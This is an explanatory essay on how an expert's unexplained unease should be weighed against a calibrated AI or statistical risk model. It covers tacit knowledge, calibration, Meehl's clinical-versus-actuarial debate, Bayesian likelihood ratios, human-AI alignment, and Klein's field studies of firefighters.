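# When an expert's unexplained unease should count against a confident AI model

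## What unease, machine confidence and calibration mean

People in medicine, aviation, engineering and many other fields now work with models that estimate the probability of what will happen next. A model here means any system that outputs a prediction or recommendation, from a formula on a card to a large AI model. Sometimes an experienced person senses that a case is going wrong but cannot explain the feeling, while a model with a good record gives a high probability that all is well. How much the feeling should count depends partly on decision theory and partly on facts about experts, models and the places where they work.

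In an invented case, a 71-year-old man is two days out from bowel surgery. Ward software uses his vital signs and blood results to estimate that his risk of serious deterioration within 24 hours is 2%. Because of that estimate, the staff plan to move him this evening to a bed where nurses check patients less often. The nurse who has looked after him since the morning thinks he doesn't look right, but she can't say what is wrong when the doctor asks.

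Her feeling is an example of unease, a person's sense that something is wrong in a case when they can't say why. Clinicians use several similar terms. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues, 2009), 27 Dutch and Belgian family doctors went through four rounds of a consensus procedure and defined a "sense of alarm" as an uneasy feeling, with a "sense of reassurance" as its opposite. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles on nurses' use of "worry" and found that the word covers intuition and a sixth sense, but also clinical concern and judgement, which can rest on measurements a nurse could report. Worry therefore counts as unease only where the nurse can't put the reasons for it into words.

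### Tacit knowledge

A person who can give no reasons may still be responding to something real. Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguished two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a face has focal awareness of the face and subsidiary awareness of the particulars she relies on without attending to them, such as the set of the eyes or the line of the jaw. Her knowledge is tacit to the extent that she cannot list these particulars. Polanyi argued that bedside diagnosis works the same way, because textbooks list the symptoms of a disease but a student learns to recognise it only by practising on patients under a teacher.

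Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables those were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result but later confirmed it. On the ward, if the doctor presses the nurse for a reason, she may give a wrong one, so a poor explanation is weak evidence against the feeling behind it.

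The expert's unease can still be wrong. Polanyi described scientific intuition as an everyday skill for guessing "with a chance of guessing right", and a prejudice can feel the same as a skill to the person who has it. Experience turns a feeling into knowledge only when there are reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them.

### What unease is not

Suppose the nurse answers that the man has passed no urine since noon and that the software does not read urine output. She now has an objection that a colleague can check and weigh, so how she felt no longer matters.

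General distrust of machines is also different from unease about a particular patient. A nurse who would dismiss a score of 2% for any patient may have good reasons, but her distrust does not vary with the patient, so it gives no information about this one. A rough way to tell distrust from unease is to check whether she accepts most low scores without comment.

People also disagree about what matters. The nurse and the surgeon might both accept the 2% and still argue about the move, because she gives more weight to a collapse in an unmonitored bed and he gives more to the patient downstairs who needs the monitored one. Or she may be thinking of the man's pain, which the software does not predict. More accurate probabilities would not settle either dispute. In practice these attitudes are usually mixed, and "I'm not happy about this" can express any of them, so it is worth asking the nurse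 which she means before weighing her words against a number.

### Calibration

The software's 2% also needs careful interpretation. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the patients to whom it gives a 2% risk deteriorate. In symbols, with Y = 1 for deterioration and b for the model's output, P(Y = 1 | output = b) = b for every value of b. Suppose the hospital follows 6,000 patients and finds the following (the figures, like the nurse, are invented).

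| Risk given by the model | Patients | Patients who deteriorated | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The match is perfect, but each row describes a group. The model was calibrated even though a hundred people deteriorated after a reassuring score of 2%. A model can also be calibrated without telling patients apart. Of the 6,000 patients, 240 (4%) deteriorated, so software that gave everybody a score of 4% would be perfectly calibrated but useless at the bedside. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that an AI model whose confidence is always equal to its overall accuracy has zero calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers get identical scores.

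Suppose 250 of the 5,000 patients in the top row had a look that an experienced nurse would recognise, and 25 of them deteriorated, against 75 of the other 4,750. The rates are 10% and about 1.6%. The model's 2% figure for the whole row is still calibrated, but it is too low by a factor of five for a group that someone at the bedside can pick out. In general, how far unease should move the figure depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often unease occurs when something is wrong than when nothing is.

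Private information is anything the person perceives or knows about a case that the model does not receive as input. If the software reads only vital signs and blood results, the colour of the man's face is private information, but his pulse is not, even if it worries the nurse.

Statisticians recognise grades of calibration, and the higher grades do not remove this problem. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, begins with mean calibration, which requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. The invented table meets a stricter standard, moderate calibration, which *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes as a match between predicted risk and event rate at each level of predicted risk. Strong calibration requires that match for every combination of the model's inputs.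 According to the title of Van Calster and colleagues' paper, it occurs "only in utopia". Even with strong calibration, the nurse's patients could have a different risk from the one predicted, because the look that distinguishes them is not an input.

Hospitals do check subgroups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes such a check by race, gender, hospital and type of insurer. But the check needs a recorded attribute, so nobody can run one for "doesn't look right" unless nurses record that judgment.

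*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers a person who forms her own confidence from everything she can see, including things the model lacks, then reads the model's probability, then decides. Her policy is monotone if more confidence that a treatment is needed, whether her own or the model's, never makes her less inclined to treat, which seems a minimal requirement of rationality. The paper proves that in infinitely many possible situations every monotone policy falls short of the best one, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk.

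This is because calibration holds on average over the person's states of mind and can fail within one of them. Among the patients who make the nurse uneasy, those with a score of 2% might be worse off than those with a score of 10%, and a nurse who always worries more as the score rises will then watch the wrong patients. The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. One remedy the two researchers offer is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the person's confidence, which again requires someone to record that confidence.

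A calibration table is also specific to the population it was built from. Software that passed its test in one hospital may fail in another with older patients, or in the same hospital five years later. The people who maintain established risk scores in heart surgery call this drift, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of that field, notes that one well-known American family of scores is periodically re-estimated.

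### How well current AI models are calibrated

Large AI models can attach a confidence to an answer, and researchers test it in the same way as a risk score. On a narrow task, a model's average confidence can closely match its accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, reached 92.8% accuracy after weighting for the mix of images, and its average confidence was 0.1 percentage points higher. Most models in the June round had been overconfident, the worst by 29 percentage points.

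The 0.1 figure measures only mean calibration, the lowest grade. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.9% of the fakes from one image generator and 80.3% of those from another. An average over all the portraits cannot show whether the model's confidence dropped on the second generator's fakes, which were harder to catch.

The same model family did far worse at forecasting its own success in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They then had it work on them for about three weeks. They excluded eight problems that had already been solved and five with faulty statements. The model's average stated chance on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, and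 it settled nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Giving every problem a 50% chance would have scored better than these forecasts. They still ranked the problems with some accuracy, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. Some of the gap probably comes from the design, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates tends to pick ones it overrates. Forecasting a proof also differs from rating an answer already given, so the portraits and the conjectures are not a controlled comparison. Still, anyone who had read only the portrait result would have badly misjudged how often a stated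 80% meant success in geometry.

Calibration varies widely even within one kind of task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examines models that judge whether a text contains fabricated or unsupported statements. Across the main group of judging models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. On one type of item, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy stayed below 50% at every confidence level between 55% and 95%.

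Older models, at least, can also be confidently wrong when information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical examination questions in which "insufficient information" replaced the correct answer. Some of the models still chose wrong answers with high confidence, even though that option hinted that information was missing. The ward software gets no such hint when it lacks the colour of a man's face.

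### Following, pausing and overriding

The ward staff have three options. They can follow the model and move the man. They can override it, which means deciding against its recommendation, and keep him in the monitored bed for the night. Or they can pause, which means delaying the action to gather more evidence without yet reversing the decision. Here, that would mean holding the move for two hours, repeating his observations and asking a senior colleague to look at him.

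An expert's unease can justify a pause even when it doesn't justify reversing the decision. In the invented figures, nine out of ten of the patients who trouble the nurse will be fine, so reversing the decision whenever she is uneasy would keep nine people in scarce beds overnight for each one who needed it. Many hospitals would refuse that. Watching all ten for two extra hours to catch the one who is about to collapse is much easier to defend, and the nurse doesn't have to be more reliable than the software to justify it. People debating experts and algorithms often leave out the pause and ask which side should win, which sets the bar for unease too high.

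A pause can also give an expert time to find the reasons for her unease. Polanyi held that people can make tacit knowledge partly explicit by attending to the particulars. With twenty minutes at the bedside, the nurse may realize that cold hands or a swollen abdomen prompted her feeling, which gives her an objection that anyone can check.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. On the ward, a nurse with this bias would read 2%, feel relieved and not go back to the bed.

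Sometimes an expert has to either follow the model or override it, because pausing would be worse. On a runway at take-off speed, or in a cardiac arrest, delay is often the worst option. A pause also helps little if it brings in no new information, since the software will give 2% again if it runs on the same readings. Pauses also take up beds and attention, and a nurse who asks for one at every bedside has in effect stopped using the model.

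## How a hunch should change a calibrated probability

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* discusses a patient, Jones. A formula gives Jones a score of .75, but the clinicians expect something different, and they have to act on one or the other. Meehl thought they should nearly always follow the formula, except in situations as clear as a broken leg.

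The broken-leg example comes from his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it with an actuarial table that gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any rare, plain fact that a formula leaves out and that makes its prediction obsolete.

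In his 1957 paper, Meehl greatly narrowed when the broken-leg example justifies an override by listing four ways in which a broken leg differs from an ordinary clinical hunch. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. It almost always keeps people at home, and the evidence for that is enormous. Nothing else about the professor is likely to reverse the effect, since no type of personality goes out more because of a fracture. And nobody needs a disputed theory to predict that the professor will stay home. A hunch that a patient's charm hides a hostility that will wreck the treatment fails on all four counts. Unexplained unease is even weaker grounds for an override, because the person who feels it can't name the fact behind it.

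Some psychologists denied that a group's success rate meant anything for an individual like Jones. Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group with an 80% reoffending rate doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life determine whether he will. When the same objection was raised in medicine, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is no guide either. His reply also applies to unease, because a nurse who reacts to a patient's look learned to recognize it from other patients. She too is reasoning from a class of cases, although nobody has written them down.

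Meehl also counted 27 studies that had compared clinicians with formulas by 1957. The formula was clearly better in 17, the two were about level in 10, and the clinicians were better in none. If clinicians had often noticed real broken legs and ignored imaginary ones, they should have beaten the formula in at least one study. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust gave as a reason that clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted by CogSci Summaries, a website of digests).

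Meehl proposed a way to test whether a hunch should count. Clinicians would record how confident they were in each case, and researchers would check whether they beat the formula on the cases where they were surest. He ends the 1954 book with the same demand, in the question "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". If the records show that the clinician's surest guesses still do worse than the formula, Meehl's advice was to ignore them.

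One of the oldest studies in the field comes close to this test. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, one point each, and compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could mark a man "uncertain" if they didn't feel able to judge his case, while the formula made a prediction for every man. Of the men the psychiatrists expected to keep parole, 85% and 80% did, against 86% for the formula. Of those they expected to break it, 30% and 51% did, against 51% for the formula. Because the comparison sets the psychiatrists' chosen cases against the formula's full list, it doesn't show how the formula did on the men they felt sure about, which is what Meehl wanted to know.

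### Why the formula usually wins

Later counts resemble Meehl's. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the formula almost always equal or superior to informal judgment. In the 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and four colleagues, which Recht summarises, the formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of 136 comparisons. The two were within five points in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found slightly better results for clinicians, who outperformed the formula in 10% of 48 comparisons.

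Recht accepts this record but calls the contest "a rigged game". Meehl restricted it to questions with a short list of possible answers and to machine-readable data. He gave the clinician and the formula the same data and scored both on their average success. Recht shows that the formula wins almost by definition under those rules.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x stand for everything the formula knows about a case, and let q(x) be the share of cases with data x that turn out badly. Anyone who works only from x has to give all those cases the same forecast p(x). If S is the penalty for a forecast, the average penalty over N cases is

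Σₓ (n(x)/N) · [ q(x)·S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x))·S(p(x), 0) ],

where n(x) is the number of cases with data x. Each bracket depends only on q(x) and the forecast, so the best forecast for each group depends only on the group's rate. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the bracket becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and it is smallest when p = q. A clinician with the same data can match a formula that has learned these rates, but can't beat it. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": whoever picks the score has already picked the best method.

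The proof assumes that the clinician and the formula share the same x, but the nurse on the invented ward sees the man's face, which the software doesn't. Once she records her unease, it becomes another column of data the software can read, and the same proof then favours a forecast that uses both the score and her unease.

The choice of score also affects how useful the nurse's unease appears. Take the 5,000 invented patients with a score of 2%, including the 250 with the look that the nurse would recognise. If the test is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, "fine" for everyone is right 98% of the time, while "trouble" for her 250 and "fine" for the rest is right only 94% of the time. By Meehl's standard of success frequency, she does worse than the table. On the Brier score she helps slightly, because splitting the group by her unease lowers the penalty from 0.0196 to 0.0193. Yet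 she has picked out 25 of the 100 patients who were about to collapse by flagging a twentieth of the group. The value of that depends on how much harm a collapse does and how much effort a second look takes, and neither score includes these.

Recht ends by urging caution about handing discretion to averages, because the person affected by a decision cares about one case. That is a fair complaint about bureaucracies, but averages are hard to avoid when deciding whether to believe a hunch. Someone who was right once may have been lucky, and only a count of right and wrong hunches can distinguish a nurse who notices real problems from one who worries a lot. The better lesson from Recht's proof is to count the right things, which here means the harm from mistakes as well as the number of correct hunches.

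### The arithmetic of unease

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a calibrated score with unease. It is easiest in odds, the chance that something is wrong divided by the chance that nothing is:

odds after unease = model's odds × likelihood ratio of unease.

Written out, with b for the model's probability and U for unease,

P(wrong | b, U) / P(fine | b, U) = b/(1 − b) × P(U | wrong, b) / P(U | fine, b).

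The last fraction is conditional on b, so someone has to measure the likelihood ratio among cases with the same model score. A ratio measured across all patients can be badly wrong, for reasons explained below.

Suppose the score is 2%, and among patients with that score the nurse is uneasy about 30% of those who will deteriorate and 5% of those who won't. The likelihood ratio is 30/5 = 6. (These are invented round numbers. Clinical studies that recorded unease supply real ones.) Out of 1,000 such patients:

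| | Will deteriorate | Will be fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse uneasy | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Nurse at ease | 14 | 931 | 945 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

She flags 55 patients and is right about six, so her unease raises the risk from 2% to 6/55, or about 11%. The formula gives the same answer, with the odds rising from 1:49 to 6:49. Her lack of concern changes the risk much less. Of the 945 patients she doesn't flag, 14 deteriorate, so the risk falls only from 2% to about 1.5%.

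A broken leg can be measured on the same scale. To lower the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to 1%, a fact has to be 891 times as common on Fridays when the professor stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg may well meet that threshold. Meehl's four conditions describe what a signal needs to have a ratio in the hundreds and for everyone to agree that it does. Unease will rarely have a ratio that high, but a ratio of 6 can be useful if the action it leads to takes little time or effort.

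### What unease has to be worth

Suppose a pause carries a loss of 1 and an undetected collapse a loss of 20, and assume for now that a pause always prevents the harm. If the risk is p, moving the patient without pausing has an average loss of 20p, so pausing is better once p is above 1/20, or 5%. Reversing the decision and keeping him in the monitored bed all night carries a loss of 10, so it is better than moving him without pausing only when p is above 10/20, or 50%.

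At 11%, the nurse's unease justifies pausing to double-check the decision, but not reversing it. Pausing for the 55 patients who worry her costs 55 and saves 6 × 20 = 120. Reversing the decision for them costs 550 and saves the same 120. Pausing for all 1,000 patients would cost 1,000 and save 400, so double-checking saves money only because her unease limits it to 55 patients.

In practice a pause will miss some of the coming collapses, and if it catches only a fraction s of them, the threshold rises to 1/(20s). At a risk of 11%, the pause is still worthwhile if it catches at least 46% of them. A senior doctor's examination might catch that many, but two more hours in bed with nobody checking on the patient would not.

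Working backwards from the thresholds shows how good unease has to be. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the model's 2% means odds of 1 to 49, so the break-even likelihood ratio for a pause is 49/19, or about 2.6. For a reversal it is 49. The bar moves with the model's score:

| Model's risk | Risk after unease with ratio 6 | Ratio needed for a pause | Ratio needed for a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
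| 0.1% | 0.6% | 53 | 999 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 5.2 | 99 |
| 2% | 10.9% | 2.6 | 49 |
| 5% | 24% | 1 | 19 |
| 20% | 60% | none | 4 |

The same unease from a nurse should therefore change nothing when the model's score is 0.1%, prompt a pause at 2% and reverse the decision at 20%. A very confident model can rightly outweigh an experienced person's alarm, but only if it is calibrated at that level of confidence. Checking that a score of 0.1% means one in a thousand takes many thousands of cases.

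The same ratio can be used to judge when an expert is making too many exceptions. If the nurse still notices 30% of the bad cases but becomes uneasy about more of the harmless ones, her ratio falls. It drops below 2.6 once she is uneasy about roughly 12% of the harmless patients, and beyond that the ward should no longer pause for her when the score is 2%, however sincere her worry is.

Unease can still lead to a reversal if other evidence supports it. Suppose a second nurse, who hasn't heard from the first, looks at the man and is uneasy too. If her unease has the same ratio and is independent, the combined ratio is 36 and the risk rises to 42%, just short of the 50% threshold. A finding during the pause could, together with the first nurse's unease, take the risk past 50% if it is at least 8.2 times as common in patients who will deteriorate as in those who won't.

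*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%, so two flags might justify a risky treatment that one would not. The second figure holds only because the doctor and the system draw on different evidence.

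### When unease repeats what the model knows

Suppose the nurse's unease comes entirely from a fast pulse and low blood pressure, which the software also reads. Of the 6,000 patients in the invented hospital, she is uneasy about 1% of those scored at 2%, 20% of those scored at 10%, and 90% of those scored at 30%. Among patients with the same score, her unease is unrelated to who deteriorates.

The ratio has to come from cases with the same score, because a nurse's overall record can be impressive without showing how much her hunches add to the score. This nurse was uneasy about 71 of the 240 patients who deteriorated (30%) and 319 of the 5,760 who didn't (5.5%). Her overall ratio is therefore 5.3, nearly as high as the useful nurse's 6. Applied to a patient with a score of 2%, it gives a risk of almost 10%, enough to justify a pause. But of the 50 patients with that score who troubled her,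 one deteriorated, which is exactly 2%. Her true ratio at that score is 1, so the pause would waste time.

Adjusting a model's probability for a hunch can count the same evidence twice, and this mistake gets worse as models improve. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examined a standard method that multiplies the model's probabilities by a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true outcome. The method assumes that the person's answer and the model's output are independent given the true outcome. The researchers proved that if the model already extracts everything from the shared data, adding an informative person's answer this way always makes the forecast worse, because the double-counting pushes the probabilities to extremes.

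They then tested it on 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people, varying the calibration of the image model. The people and the model had the same pictures, and the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. In a second test, on images of skin lesions, other programs stood in for the human. When the stand-in had only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, which the image model lacked, the best-calibrated model did produce the best combination. When the stand-in had the same image as the model, the worst-calibrated model produced the most accurate combination. A logistic regression is a poor substitute for a nurse, but it lets researchers control exactly what information the "human" has, which no ward study can do.

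People seem prone to the same error when they combine evidence in their heads. Economists call it correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues modeled it mathematically using an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. When overlap is low, the system improves a person's decisions even if she neglects the correlation. When overlap is intermediate, a weak system makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps enough to offset the double-counting. When overlap is high, the system never improves her decisions, so the choice is between leaving her to decide alone and letting the system decide. The model assumes normally distributed cues, so the boundaries between these cases are illustrative.

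Their argument also implies that an expert's unease can become less informative over time. The overlap between the model's information and the expert's stays roughly constant while the model gets better at using the same kinds of data, but it can change when the model gains a new sensor. If the hospital adds a camera that reads skin colour, the model will also have information about the look that the nurse reacts to. The ratio of 6 that the hospital measured last year would then be too high, perhaps by a lot, even though her skill hasn't changed.

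Little is certain without records of how the expert and the model behave together. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that, given only the calibrated confidences of two or more forecasters, no fixed rule for merging them, other than trivial ones, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst forecaster. Byun and Wilder (2026) found in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the person's errors and the AI's tend to fall in opposite directions, a decision-maker can combine them in a way that is sure to improve on average, even without knowing exactly how good each one's information is. That guarantee doesn't hold for an expert whose mistakes are just like the model's.

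Private information also limits how far a hospital can automate the choice between nurse and software. In a common design, a program selects which cases to refer to a person, usually those where she is more likely than the software to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a rule can't identify the cases where she is more accurate because of something only she can see, since the rule uses the same data as the model. It treats all patients with the same vital signs and blood results alike. If the nurse is on average no better than the software for that group, the program will never refer any of them to her, even the man with the bad colour. So the nurse needs to be able to start a pause herself.

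### Why a calibrated model can still mislead

Few people will work out odds at a bedside. The natural shortcut is a monotone policy, in which more worry or a higher score never makes the nurse less willing to pause. The proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that this shortcut can fail contains a small example that is easy to fill with numbers. Let the nurse have three levels of worry and the software three possible scores. Six combinations occur, equally often, and each has a true risk of either 2% or 20%:

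| Nurse's worry | Score 8% | Score 11% | Score 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | does not occur | does not occur |
| Middle | 2% | 20% | does not occur |
| High | 20% | 2% | 20% |

The software is calibrated, since the three risks under "8%" average 8% and the two under "11%" average 11%. The nurse's worry is also informative, because the average risk rises from 2% to 11% to 14% as she becomes more worried. But among patients with a score of 11%, the ones who worry her most are safe and the ones who worry her moderately are in danger. That could happen if, at that score, some harmless condition produced dramatic symptoms.

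With the pause threshold at 5%, the best policy is to pause in the three cells marked 20%. Someone who follows the shortcut can't do that, because if she pauses for a patient with middling worry and a score of 11%, she must also pause when the score is the same and her worry is greater, which wastes a pause. Her best available policy loses 0.80 units per patient, compared with 0.70 for the ideal one. The difference is small here because the penalty for pausing is small. The same constraint would do more harm if she had to choose between moving the patient and a reversal with a large penalty.

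Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property alignment. A model is aligned with its user if the true risk never falls when the user's confidence and the model's both rise or stay the same. In symbols, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′),

where h is the user's own confidence that something is wrong, formed before seeing the model's b. The table breaks this rule at (middle, 11%) and (high, 11%), and again at (high, 8%) and (high, 11%). Under perfect alignment some policy that follows the shortcut is the best possible one. If violations are small, some such policy comes close to the best, with a shortfall at most proportional to the size of the violations.

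Calibrating the model at each level of the user's confidence, known as multicalibration, secures alignment because it makes P(Y = 1 | h, b) = b at every level h. A higher b then always means a higher risk, whatever the nurse feels. In the example, the recalibrated software would report 2% or 20% for each patient. That number would already include the Bayesian update for her worry, so she could act on it alone.

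The nurse has to record her worry before she sees the score. To estimate the 11% risk among uneasy nurses' patients to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital would need about 415 flagged patients. At 55 flags per 1,000 patients, that takes about 7,500 patients with a score of 2%. A large hospital could collect that many cases, but no single nurse will see them all, so the hospital would have to combine records from nurses whose unease may not be equally reliable.

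Some evidence suggests that misalignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating a painting or guessing from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In all four, people did better after seeing the AI's confidence than before. They did better than the AI alone only when recognising cities, the task in which the AI was almost perfectly aligned with them. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment. Also, nobody in the study was an expert whose unease rested on years of practice.

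Alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience when to trust the model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total utility a learner loses over T cases compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let |H| be the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes and |B| the number of values the model can give. Without alignment, any learner faces some situations in which regret grows at least as fast as √(|H|·|B|·T). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(|H|·T·log T), which does not depend on |B|.

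With four levels of worry and 13 possible scores, an unaligned user has to learn 52 combinations separately, while an aligned user needs only four score cut-offs, one for each level of worry. For example, if the nurse's likelihood ratio of 6 held at every score, she should pause above a score of about 6.7% when she is at ease and above about 0.9% when she is uneasy.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their method on the four earlier tasks and on data from an experiment with 703 card players in which the degree of alignment varied. Alignment was always imperfect, but on every task except the census one, the methods that relied on it learned faster than one that treated every combination separately. On the census task, the true risk often did not rise with the model's confidence, even among people who felt equally sure.

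The result assumes that the learner finds out what would have happened under either decision. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the culture comes back finds out, because the culture shows whether the drug was right, but a nurse who calls for a pause often doesn't. If the senior doctor adjusts the man's fluids and he is well in the morning, nobody can tell whether the pause saved him or he was one of the 49 who were never in danger. A pause that works can be recorded as a false alarm, and a hospital that calculates the likelihood ratio from those records will set it too low.

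## Field studies of how experts sense that something is wrong

Researchers have interviewed firefighters, nurses and other experienced people about emergencies they handled, to learn how an expert can react to a sign she can't name. A likelihood ratio measures how strong her unease is as evidence, but it doesn't explain how she came to feel it. The interviews belong to a field called naturalistic decision making, which studies how people make decisions at work rather than in a laboratory.

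*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, traces the field to research on chess. Kahneman spent much of his career showing where intuition fails, while Klein has mostly studied where it works. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, which mediocre players often didn't consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

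### The recognition-primed decision model

In 1984 the US Army Research Institute asked for proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. Klein's team interviewed firefighters. Klein recalled in *Insight* (2011) that in a practice interview, one firefighter said he couldn't think of a single decision he had made in 12 years of command, because he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the man said there wasn't one and that "you just know."

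In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the story without interruption. The interviewer then arranged it on a timeline and went back over every point where someone could have acted differently, asking what the officer had seen and known, and what a less experienced officer might have done. The interviews produced 156 decision points. The officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. At 127 of the points, they recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action without considering any other. They compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases.

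Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes what the commanders were doing. One commander saw smoke at the back of a family house and took it for a kitchen fire, which he had dealt with many times. That gave him signs to watch, an expectation of what would happen next, a goal and a course of action, so he sent a crew inside with a hose. In the model, the commander keeps checking events against his expectations and reconsiders what kind of fire it is if they don't match. If they do match and he has a few seconds, he imagines carrying out the action, then goes ahead, adjusts it or drops it for the next one that occurs to him. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, calls these two parts the pattern-matching loop and the mental simulation loop.

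A rescue in the 1988 study illustrates the model, which explains how experts quickly find a workable option but not necessarily the best one. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was lying semi-conscious across the supports of a road sign. The commander considered the standard harness, imagined the strain on her back and rejected it. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons, then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. Afterwards he realised that a rope would have worked better.

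In this model, unease comes from checking events against expectations. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source. After about 30 seconds it hadn't, and he began to worry that he didn't know where the fire was. His crew on the roof then reported that it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, so he climbed up to feel it himself before ordering everyone off.

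In *Sources of Power*, Klein suggests that a broken pattern is hard to put into words because the person is reacting to a deviation from what is normal, rather than recognising something familiar. Sometimes the deviation is only that an expected event didn't happen. Novices miss it because they weren't expecting the event.

### The captain and the basement fire

The field's best-known case involves a fire officer whom Klein and colleagues call Captain L, though he is usually described as a lieutenant. About ten years before he was interviewed, he led a hose crew into a house that showed smoke but no flames. They found flames in an adjoining room and sprayed them, but the flames kept coming back. He had no idea what was going on, but he suddenly ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he had never suspected. He attributed his decision to a "sixth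 sense".

When researchers interviewed him, they found more ordinary cues. The room was much too hot for the flames he could see, the water wasn't cooling it, and it was strangely quiet. A fire under the floor explains all three, because the water never reached it and the room above could be both hot and quiet. The researchers inferred that the mismatch itself had alarmed him, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. He could feel the heat because he had left the ear flaps of his mask open, as he usually did.

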